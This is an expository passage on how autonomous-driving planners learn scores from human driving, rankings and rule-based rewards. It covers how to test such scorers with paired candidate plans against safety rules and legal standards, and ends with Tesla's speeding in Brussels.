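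Cornelisse and colleagues looked for a way to avoid tuning nine terms. Their reward is 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. On its own, this allows some strange driving, since a car can reach its destination safely in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. They therefore trained a small network to imitate between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving, froze it, and penalised the self-play driver for departing from it:

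$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_H \,\|\, \pi\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_H$ is the imitating network's probability for each action, $\pi$ is the self-play driver's, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this divergence counts.

They tested the drivers in 10,000 new scenes in which all other road users repeated their recorded movements. The figures are percentages.

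| Training | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| Self-play with human data | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Imitation with closed-loop fine-tuning | 30 hours | 3.3 | 6.8 | 1.6 |
| | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

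Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. In an example from Cornelisse and colleagues, the driver trained by self-play alone squeezes through narrow gaps, while the one also trained on human data waits for others to pass. People expect each other to wait in such places, and a driver trained only with copies of itself cannot learn this.

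The human data also made the car leave the road about twice as often. A network trained on half an hour of driving is probably not very good at staying on the road, and the penalty pulls the self-play driver towards that network's behavior. The car completed 96.7 percent of trips without a collision or leaving the road when trained without human data, and 96.8 percent when trained with 30 minutes of it, so the drop in collisions mostly offset the extra road departures.

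This method could also let human habits back in. Suppose the imitating network gives a rolling stop a probability of 0.7 and a full stop 0.3. At an empty junction both reach the destination without a crash, so apart from a small discount for arriving later, the reward hardly distinguishes them. The KL penalty is lowest when the self-play driver also rolls 70 percent of the time. Where a roll would often cause a crash in simulation, the reward can outweigh the penalty. Human data therefore has the most influence where the reward is nearly silent, and habits that seldom lead to a crash are found in exactly those places. (The drivers in this experiment couldn't have learned this particular habit, because their inputs described lanes and road edges but not stop signs.)

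### Learning from corrections and rankings

A developer can also use people as critics by training the scorer on moments when a supervising driver takes over. But Ren and colleagues found that many takeovers are late or unnecessary.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compensates for late takeovers by also training on the second before each one. Nobody was correcting the car during that second, so there is no better path to copy. But the planner produces a short instruction in words before it produces a path, and the researchers can write that instruction afterwards. For example, if the takeover prevented a collision, the planner learns that one second earlier it should have produced a warning to stop. It later practises in reconstructions of the same scenes, with a reward that penalises collisions and distance from the corrected path.

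Gao and colleagues' planner scored 89.72 on Bench2Drive, a simulated driving test, 4.93 points more than the model they started from, and its average time to collision rose by about 12 percent. However, the corrections came from a rule-based program that had full knowledge of the simulation and took over under fixed conditions, such as a predicted collision within one second. They chose the program partly for its consistency. The results therefore show that earlier labels help when the corrector is reliable, but not what to do about a nervous supervisor who takes over for no good reason.

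A takeover can also be used as a comparison, in which the driver's path only has to be better than what the car was about to do. Braking late is still better than not braking, so the comparison is correct even if the driver took over late. It is wrong only when the takeover was unnecessary.

Learning from comparisons is an older idea for surpassing the people who provide the examples. In 2019, Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from demonstrations that somebody has ranked from worst to best. If demonstration $j$ ranks above demonstration $i$, training raises

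$$\frac{\exp r(\tau_j)}{\exp r(\tau_i) + \exp r(\tau_j)}$$

This is DriveIRL's softmax with two candidates, except that the higher-ranked path replaces the human's. The learned reward can rate an unseen path above every demonstration, and in video games and simulated robot tasks, T-REX often did much better than the best demonstration it was trained on. If an instructor gives recordings with longer time gaps a higher rank, the reward may favour a gap longer than any driver left. It may also favour an excessive gap, such as ten seconds, because the ranking doesn't show when a longer gap stops being better. An instructor who underestimates the risk of following closely will build that mistake into the ranking.

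D-REX, by the same group, doesn't need the instructor. It trains a network to imitate the demonstrations, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the network's actions, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. This could work well against lapses, which resemble noise. It wouldn't correct a rolling stop, because the least noisy version rolls through the stop sign most smoothly and so ranks highest.

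Rankings can also come from a program. Rao and colleagues tried a similar pairwise loss, using the benchmark's evaluator to rank each pair of candidates. The loss lowered PDMS by 0.34 on real scenes and raised it by 0.26 on a mixture of real and simulated ones.

### Faults that enter through the rules

Training a scorer without the human path removes some human faults. The Xiaomi teacher's reward accounts for speeding, and the teacher's speed-limit scores on nuPlan were between 97.7 and 99.2 out of 100. But rules can correct only the habits they cover, and EPDMS has no rule for stop signs.

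At the empty junction, the roll earned a higher PDMS than the full stop because it made more progress. Under EPDMS, the roll gets 1.00 and the stop 0.88. If each candidate has a probability of 0.5, the average mark is 0.94. Without its rescaling of marks, the ZTRS formula gives a push of $0.5 \times (1.00 - 0.94) = 0.03$ on the roll's score and −0.03 on the stop's. Every later pass pushes in the same direction. The scorer would learn to roll even if every recorded driver had stopped, whereas a scorer trained to imitate those drivers would learn to stop.

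Li and colleagues show examples in which ZTRS stays stationary at stop signs, but they don't report how often it does so, and crossing traffic or something else in the scene could be the reason. The variants that Rao and colleagues generate have the same weakness, because none of the checks on them covers stop signs or traffic lights. Human paths that scored below 95 had almost always lost marks only for progress, so an "improved" path usually goes further.

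The clearest evidence of a fault that came from the rules concerns red lights. The Xiaomi teacher's reward doesn't penalize running them. In a separate, smaller experiment, the researchers gave a driving model the state of the lights but no reward for obeying them, and counted violations in scenes where the human driver had complied. The violation rate was 3.88 percent. Adding a reward for obeying lights cut it to 2.03 percent. It also lowered all six nuPlan scores by 1.2 to 3.1 points, because nuPlan doesn't count red-light violations, so choosing by score would favor the version that ran more red lights.

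*DriveZero* also shows scenes where the human driver hesitates or stays stopped with a clear road ahead, while the planner drives on. Some of these drivers may have been needlessly slow, but PDMS would also reward driving on if the human had been waiting at a stop sign.

Designers also choose the size of each penalty. The Xiaomi teacher loses 1 point for a collision, but the penalty for leaving the road starts from a base of 2 and varies with speed. If the only way to avoid hitting someone is to drive off the road, this reward may favour the collision. Li and colleagues tested the balance between aims directly. A version of ZTRS trained only on safety scores got 98.6 for avoiding collisions and 72.0 overall on the benchmark. Adding scores for progress and comfort to the training raised the overall score to 85.3 but lowered the collision score to 97.8, which means the points lost for collisions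 rose by more than half.

Close following can also persist when a scorer is trained on rule-based scores instead of human driving. Steady following at a gap of 1.35 seconds passes NAVSIM's time-to-collision check unless the vehicle ahead brakes in the recording, so the rules don't favor a gap of 2.5 seconds.

Human bias could still enter through the recorded traffic. If the recorded driver yielded, the pedestrian steps out, and any candidate plan that drives on hits her in the simulation and scores zero. If the driver didn't yield, she stays at the kerb and a plan that drives on loses no marks. If the recorded drivers yielded less often to Black pedestrians, as drivers did in the Portland experiment, the simulation would penalise driving on less often when the person waiting is Black. ZTRS works from camera images, so its scorer could in principle learn to score plans differently by the pedestrian's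 race, without using a human path as its target.

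## How to test a scorer against safety standards

A developer can test a scorer without putting a car on the road. The scorer scores each candidate plan for a scene, so the developer can write two plans for the same scene, one safer than the other, and check which scores higher. Repeating this over many scenes shows how often the scorer prefers a plan with a particular fault. The result doesn't depend on what a human driver did in those scenes, unlike displacement error or a score that uses NAVSIM's human-reference filter.

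### Pairs of candidates that differ in one respect

| Fault | Safer candidate | Worse candidate | Control scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling stop | Stops at the line | Crosses the line at 2.5 m/s | Same junction without the stop sign |
| Speeding | 30 mph in a 30 mph zone | 33 mph | Same road with a 40 mph limit |
| Close following | Time gap of 2.0 s | Time gap of 0.8 s | Vehicle ahead moved much further away |
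| Unequal treatment | Passes midway between two pedestrians | Passes closer to one of them | Same scene with the pedestrians swapped |

The first three controls catch a scorer that passes for the wrong reason, such as favouring slow candidates. That scorer would correctly rank the full stop, the lower speed and the longer gap higher, but it would also wrongly rank stopping higher at a junction with no stop sign.

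It is hard to build a pair of plans that differ only in whether the car stops fully or rolls through the stop line. The full stop takes longer and usually needs harder braking, so a scorer could rate the roll higher because it is more comfortable. Starting both plans further from the line removes most of the difference in braking. A car travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres before the line, needs steady braking of 1.67 m/s² to stop and 1.56 m/s² to slow to 2.5 m/s. The developer also needs pairs that start close to the line, because a planner that replans ten times a second can still switch to the roll there.

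Both candidates should come from the planner's own generator if possible. A hand-drawn path may have a shape that wasn't in the scorer's training data, and its score may reflect that shape more than the stop. If the generator can't produce a full stop, the developer has found a fault before running the test.

For the pedestrian pair, with one person standing on each side of the lane, the scorer should prefer the middle path whichever side each person is on. If the planner works from camera images, the developer can edit the picture to change only a pedestrian's skin colour or apparent age. DriveIRL's scorer receives no information about appearance, so the test for a planner like that has to start from the images and include perception. The field experiments in Portland and Las Vegas measured yielding rather than clearance, so another pair should compare yielding with driving on when someone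 is waiting at the kerb.

The developer should record the winning path's margin as well as which path wins. If the middle path wins by 2.0 points in one arrangement and by 0.5 in the other, the scorer passes both times, but the difference shows that it treats the two people unequally. In a busier scene, a small advantage in comfort could then send the car closer to one of them.

Some pairs have no clearly worse candidate. When all the surrounding traffic is doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, people may reasonably disagree about whether 30 or 33 is safer. *DriveJudge* (2026) describes the same difficulty with the pairs that Song and colleagues collected for DriveCritic. Its researchers removed pairs by hand when neither path had a clear advantage, because forcing a choice adds noise. A developer who removes such pairs has to do so before seeing the scores, because afterward it is too easy to call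 every failure ambiguous.

Each pair should run twice, first with the scorer alone and then with the safety filter in place. If the scorer prefers the worse candidate and the filter removes it, the preference is still a fault, but the car won't follow that plan. Sometimes the filter removes both candidates, as DriveIRL's would at a steady 10 m/s, where even a two-second gap is slightly too short. Those pairs need a separate count, because the car will follow neither candidate.

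### What 300 passes show

Suppose the scorer prefers the safer candidate in all of 300 independent pairs. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is

$$(1-p)^{300}$$

If a scorer fails each independent test with probability $p$, the chance that it passes all 300 tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.01, so a developer who sees no failures can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. With three failures, the upper bound would be about 2.6 percent.

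Finding a habit takes far fewer pairs. If a scorer rates a rolling stop above a full stop at half of all stop signs, it has about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten independent pairs. The larger number helps rule out rarer failures, such as favoring the rolling stop only where the stop line is set well back from the junction.

The bound applies only to the kind of scene the developer sampled, so pairs from daytime Las Vegas provide no bound for a wet night in Pittsburgh. The pairs also have to be independent, and 300 moments from one approach to one stop sign count as little more than one pair. With four faults and 300 passes for each, the chance that all four bounds hold is about 81 percent if the tests are independent. Keeping 95 percent confidence for all four together raises each bound to about 1.5 percent.

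A failure rate of 1 percent per ranking could still matter. A car makes forty or fifty selections as it approaches a stop sign. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of favouring a rolling stop, over a third of approaches would include at least one wrong selection. Most of these would last a tenth of a second and do no harm, but one just before the line might cause harm. The developer therefore also needs closed-loop simulation, which can show whether the car stops.

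Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, explain why test driving alone can't settle such questions. They want automated cars to cause at most one death per billion hours, a thousand times fewer than human drivers. Testing whether a system meets that target would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, and the test would have to start over after any change to the planning software. Paired tests are easy to repeat after each change, but another objection in the paper applies to them. If developers tune a system to pass a fixed set of scenarios, passing is no longer good evidence about other scenarios. Some pairs should therefore stay hidden from the people who train the scorer.

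Random sampling can also miss the worst scenes, so it makes sense to search for them too. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) describes each scenario by ranges, such as a target speed between 7 and 10 m/s for another car, and uses software to search those ranges for rule violations. It used 200 common scenarios and 27 based on collision reports. Depending on the set, a simple rule-based driver broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 percent of the samples. Because the software searches for failures and the rules include minor ones, these figures are not failure rates on the road. The search is useful for finding scenes that a developer can turn into new pairs.

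### Checking the reward itself

Pairs test a scorer from outside, but a developer who can calculate a planner's total reward for a whole trip can run other checks. Knox and colleagues compared a trip in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one in which it stays parked. Almost anyone would choose the parked car. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could estimate both totals, seven gave the crash a higher total.

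They also calculated how many crashes a reward function tolerates. Let $G_{\text{crash}}$ be the total for the trip that ends in a crash, $G_{\text{idle}}$ the total for staying parked and $G_{\text{succ}}$ the total for a successful trip. The reward treats driving and staying parked as equally good when the share of successful trips is

$$p = \frac{G_{\text{idle}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{succ}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

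In their worked example the totals are −10, −5 and 10, so $p = 5/20 = 0.25$. This reward would rather drive than stay parked as long as more than one trip in four succeeds. For trips of 1 km, the distance per crash at that point is

$$\left(\frac{0.25}{0.75} + 0.5\right) \times 1 \text{ km} = 0.83 \text{ km}$$

The 0.5 is the half-trip driven before each crash. A reward that Isele and colleagues published in 2018 for a simulated car crossing junctions did even worse here, although it was one of the two that passed the first check. It adds 1 for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every 0.2 seconds that pass. Knox and colleagues estimated total rewards of −10.1 for a crash, −1 for waiting until time runs out and 0.8 for success. That makes $p$ about 0.83, or one crash every 110 metres of driving. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than Knox and colleagues'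 rough estimate for a drunk American teenager.

This calculation doesn't work for a scorer trained like DriveIRL's. Suppose that at a green light such a scorer gives a probability of 98.9 percent to driving on, 1 percent to staying still and 0.1 percent to hitting a parked car. Under the softmax, driving on scores 6.9 points more than the crash, and staying still scores 2.3 points more. The formula gives $p = 2.3/6.9$, or one third, which would make two crashes acceptable for every successful trip. But the figure mostly reflects how rarely drivers stay still at a green light. The recordings also contain no crashes, so they don't determine the crash candidate's score.

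The order of scores within one scene is still meaningful, so the developer can add a candidate that stays stationary and one that crashes, and check which ranks higher. Two more of the checks work for a scorer that only ranks paths. One is to look for missing attributes, since anything the reward leaves out can't affect the score. DriveIRL's list of six features alone shows that its scorer can't take account of stop signs. The other is to take a path with an observed fault, change it just enough to remove the fault, and compare the two total scores.

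Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, looked for the shortest test that could prove a machine's values acceptable. They count a machine as aligned if its behaviour is the best possible under the tester's reward. Their proof assumes that the machine always maximises its own reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the tester also uses. The tester may be able to read the weights directly. If not, it is enough to know which of two paths the machine prefers. Each correct preference for path $B$ over path $A$ narrows the possible weights $w'$:

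$$w'^{\top}\left(\Phi(B) - \Phi(A)\right) > 0$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a path. Enough of these conditions leave only acceptable weights, and the tester can drop any question whose answer follows from the others.

In the simple stop-sign reward, a driver loses one point per second and $p$ points for rolling through the sign. If a machine with this reward prefers a stop that delays it ten seconds to rolling through, its $p$ must be above 10, so it will also prefer a stop that delays it three seconds. One question therefore covers every shorter delay. In a simulated driving task with an artificial human, Brown and colleagues' six-question test correctly classified every reward they tried. A test built from real people's preferences in a pilot was right 72 percent of the time.

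Such a short test would prove little about DriveIRL or TreeIRL. DriveIRL's score is a weighted sum, but a neural network calculates the terms, and the tester doesn't share them. The scorer could prefer a ten-second stop at one junction, yet prefer rolling through the next junction to stopping there for three seconds. Without the assumption that links the two answers, the tester has to check many pairs of plans and can get only a statistical bound.

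### Formal rules for the worse candidate

Every pair requires a decision about which candidate is worse. For following distance, the formula in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed at Mobileye, can make that decision. They based it on the legal duty of care. A car should never cause a collision and should allow for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, but nothing can protect it from every mistake, since a car boxed in on all sides has nowhere to go. The minimum distance behind another vehicle is

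$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the car behind, $v_f$ is the speed of the vehicle in front and $\rho$ is the response time. The formula assumes that the car behind accelerates at $a$ during the response time, which is the worst case. The car behind then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

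The result depends heavily on these values. The table uses two illustrative sets, with both vehicles travelling at 10 m/s.

| | Cautious | Lenient |
|---|---|---|
| Response time $\rho$ | 1.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Acceleration during the response $a$ | 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² |
| Own braking $b_{\min}$ | 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Braking in front $b_{\max}$ | 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Minimum distance | 22.8 m | 6.0 m |
| As a time gap | 2.3 s | 0.6 s |

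Both candidates in the following pair fail with the cautious values and pass with the lenient ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the choice of values to discussions with regulators. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the RSS line between assertive and aggressive driving as social, because it depends on what a particular society accepts. If a regulator set the values by measuring how people drive, the close following that is common among drivers would become the standard, and a scorer that had learned it would pass.

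Once the values are set, the rule is precise enough for formal proof. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to show that cars obeying the rule along a lane don't collide. The proof doesn't cover a vehicle that stops faster than $b_{\max}$, for example because it hits something. RSS also concerns responsibility for collisions, so it is little help in detecting a slow roll through an empty junction with a clear view.

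### Ranked rules and human judgement

In real traffic, a car often has to break one rule to keep another, such as crossing a lane line to avoid hitting a cyclist who has fallen. A rulebook handles this by ranking the rules. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of $2^m$, where $m$ is the number of rules ranked below it, and add up the weights of the broken rules. In their example of four rules, the top one weighs 8, the next 4, and the two at the bottom 1 each, so breaking the top rule adds more to the total than breaking the other three together. In NAVSIM's average score, by contrast, extra progress can make up for some collisions.

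A rule can also measure how bad a violation is. Their speed rule squares the largest excess over the limit, so driving 45 mph in a 30 mph zone counts 25 times as much as driving 33 mph. This would suit the speeding pair, where the developer may want to treat small and large excesses differently.

Chang and colleagues tested whether their rulebook's ranking matched people's judgement using Reasonable Crowd, a public dataset of 92 scenarios in which people compared possible paths. The rulebook agreed with the overall human preference on 80.9 percent of the pairs. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, reached 82.3 percent after being trained on the answers. There was little room to do better, since the median annotator agreed with the overall preference only about 84 percent of the time. Reordering the rules for each scenario raised the rulebook's agreement to about 86 percent,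 but they chose those orders using the same answers they measured agreement against.

In one disagreement, several pedestrians were walking close to the car. The rulebook favoured swerving to leave more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had created the small gap themselves. A small change in wording, requiring only the centre of the car to stay on the correct side of the road instead of the whole car, also changed 69 of the rulebook's preferences.

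Human judgements of this kind reflect what people approve of when they watch driving, which may be stricter than how they drive themselves. Annotators can still share a mistake. If most of them consider a rolling stop harmless, a rulebook tuned to their answers will rank it as harmless. None of the 19 rules that Chang and colleagues collected covers stop signs or traffic lights, so a rolling stop at an empty junction breaks none of them.

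*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), the paper that introduced rulebooks, treats adapting to local driving culture as an advantage, as long as safety rules keep the highest priority. That ranking protects against habits that break a safety rule outright. But a habit such as rolling through stop signs, which usually breaks only a lower-priority traffic rule, could be allowed again as local culture.

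### The driver the law has in mind

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and roads safer overall. A vehicle must also be able to drive itself legally, which the Act defines as driving with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government collected evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

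UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, requires that automated lane keeping systems on motorways and similar roads not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For cut-ins, the regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to react, then brakes at up to 0.774 g. Its minimum following gap rises from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general, which also uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark, and sent it to a vote in June.

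Neither standard describes a typical driver. British courts already use the same phrase, "competent and careful driver", for careless driving, which means driving below what would be expected of such a driver. It is no defence that most people drive that way. Many British drivers speed on 30 mph roads, so a developer can't show that a scorer meets this standard by showing that its scores match how they drive.

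The standards don't require an ideal driver either. The driver in the UN model takes more than a second to respond, and a car still complies if it has a crash that couldn't have been prevented. The minimum gap of 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h is well below the three seconds advised in the US. The invented driver who follows at 1.35 seconds would fail at that speed but almost pass at 36 km/h.

Waymo uses a more demanding model for one part of driving, responding to danger. Its NIEON driver (non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict) is never drunk, tired or distracted, but takes as long to respond as an attentive person would. Its attention is an ideal that few people could match for a whole day. In 2022 Waymo published simulations of reconstructed fatal crashes that replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's error with either NIEON or Waymo's own software. NIEON avoided 62.5 percent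 of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75 percent. Because NIEON only models responses to danger, it can't show whether a car should have stopped at a sign.

The choice of standard therefore affects what counts as a failure in the paired test.

| Standard | Roll at an empty junction | 33 mph in a 30 mph zone | Gap of 0.8 s at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSS distance rule | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the chosen values |
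| Rules collected by Chang and colleagues | Not covered | Violation | Depends on the chosen threshold |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Violation on the roads it covers |
| Careful and competent driver | Fault | Fault, though a small one | Probably a fault |
| Waymo's NIEON | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Traffic law is the simplest standard for the first two columns, because the developer needs only the stop line and the speed limit, not a model of a driver.

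### Deployed cars seen from outside

Regulators and road-safety groups usually can't run pairs through a company's scorer, so they can only observe how the car drives. Johanna.be's *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (24 September 2026) reports such a test of Tesla's supervised driving system by a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. The car exceeded the limit on 55 percent of the tested stretches of 30 km/h road in the Brussels region, and averaged 44 km/h on those stretches. In 20 km/h residential zones, it exceeded the limit in 42 percent of cases. The group still found the car generally cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists.

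The test was small, covering about 400 km over three days in July, according to *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. The 42 percent comes from only 12 residential zones. Tesla didn't respond to Reuters. Earlier in September, it had released a study claiming that cars using the system don't speed excessively and match the speed of surrounding traffic. Even if that is true, it compares the cars with typical drivers, while the Belgian group measured compliance with the law.

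A car that drove 44 km/h in a 30 zone may have been following a wrong speed limit rather than a habit learned from human drivers. In many cases the car recognised the 30 km/h sign and then displayed a limit of 50. Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that the display changed a few seconds after the sign, with no new sign in sight, and that the car then adjusted its speed. It also reports that the display was wrong on about 90 percent of the stretches. If the planner used the displayed limit, 44 km/h was within it.

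A zone sign applies until another sign ends the zone, and software that treats it as an ordinary sign could stop applying it too early. Local defaults may also contribute. The Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* explains that 30 km/h is the general rule in Brussels and only certain major roads allow 50 or 70, so software that assumes the usual 50 in towns would be wrong on most streets there. The signs seem to have been clear enough, since Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* reports that a Citroën C3 identified all seven speed limits in a comparison, while the Tesla got six wrong.

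Programming is another possible cause. Jalopnik also reports that the European Transport Safety Council says two Tesla features, "speed offset" and "contextual max speed", break UN and EU rules. The Belgian testers used the standard mode with the offset switched off, so the offset was not the cause, but the software may have other rules for when to exceed a limit.

The wrong limit seems the best explanation for much of the speeding, but a learned habit is still possible. The stretches where the display correctly showed 30 would help distinguish the two. If the car kept to 30 there, the wrong limit probably caused the speeding elsewhere. If it still drove at 44, a learned preference or a programmed rule is more likely. Comparing its speed with that of nearby cars would also help, because a system that matches surrounding traffic should slow down wherever other drivers do.

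Similar doubts apply elsewhere. University of Queensland (2026) published an account of 100 days with Tesla's system in which the car weaved from side to side at a small bridge that human drivers cross without thinking. The car also had trouble with time-restricted speed limits, such as those near schools. If it drove too fast past a school, it may have failed to determine whether the lower limit applied at that hour, even though the error looks like a human fault.

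Rolling stops that look much the same from the kerb can have different causes, even in one company's cars. The rolling stops in Tesla's 2022 recall came from an optional function that engineers had written, while the car in the 2023 live stream ran software trained on video of people driving.

Official records don't usually identify the cause either. Popular Science reports that police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. California has since created a "notice of noncompliance", which puts the violation on record and can count against the company's permit. With Tesla's system in Europe, the driver remains responsible for any speeding because RDW, the Dutch regulator that approved the system, classes it as driver assistance.

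The company can go further because it has the logs and the software. For the speeding in Brussels, its engineers could replay the same scenes in three steps:

1. They correct the speed limit that the planner receives. If the speeding stops, perception or the map caused it.
2. They switch off every programmed allowance above the limit. If the speeding stops now, a written rule caused it.
3. If the speeding continues and the planner has a separate scorer, they give the scorer pairs at 30 and 44 km/h. A preference for 44 means that the scorer learned the fault.

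A learned fault could still come from a rule-based training mark that rewards progress rather than from the recorded drivers. To find out which caused it, the engineers would have to retrain the scorer on recordings without the speeding, keep everything else the same, and run the pairs again.
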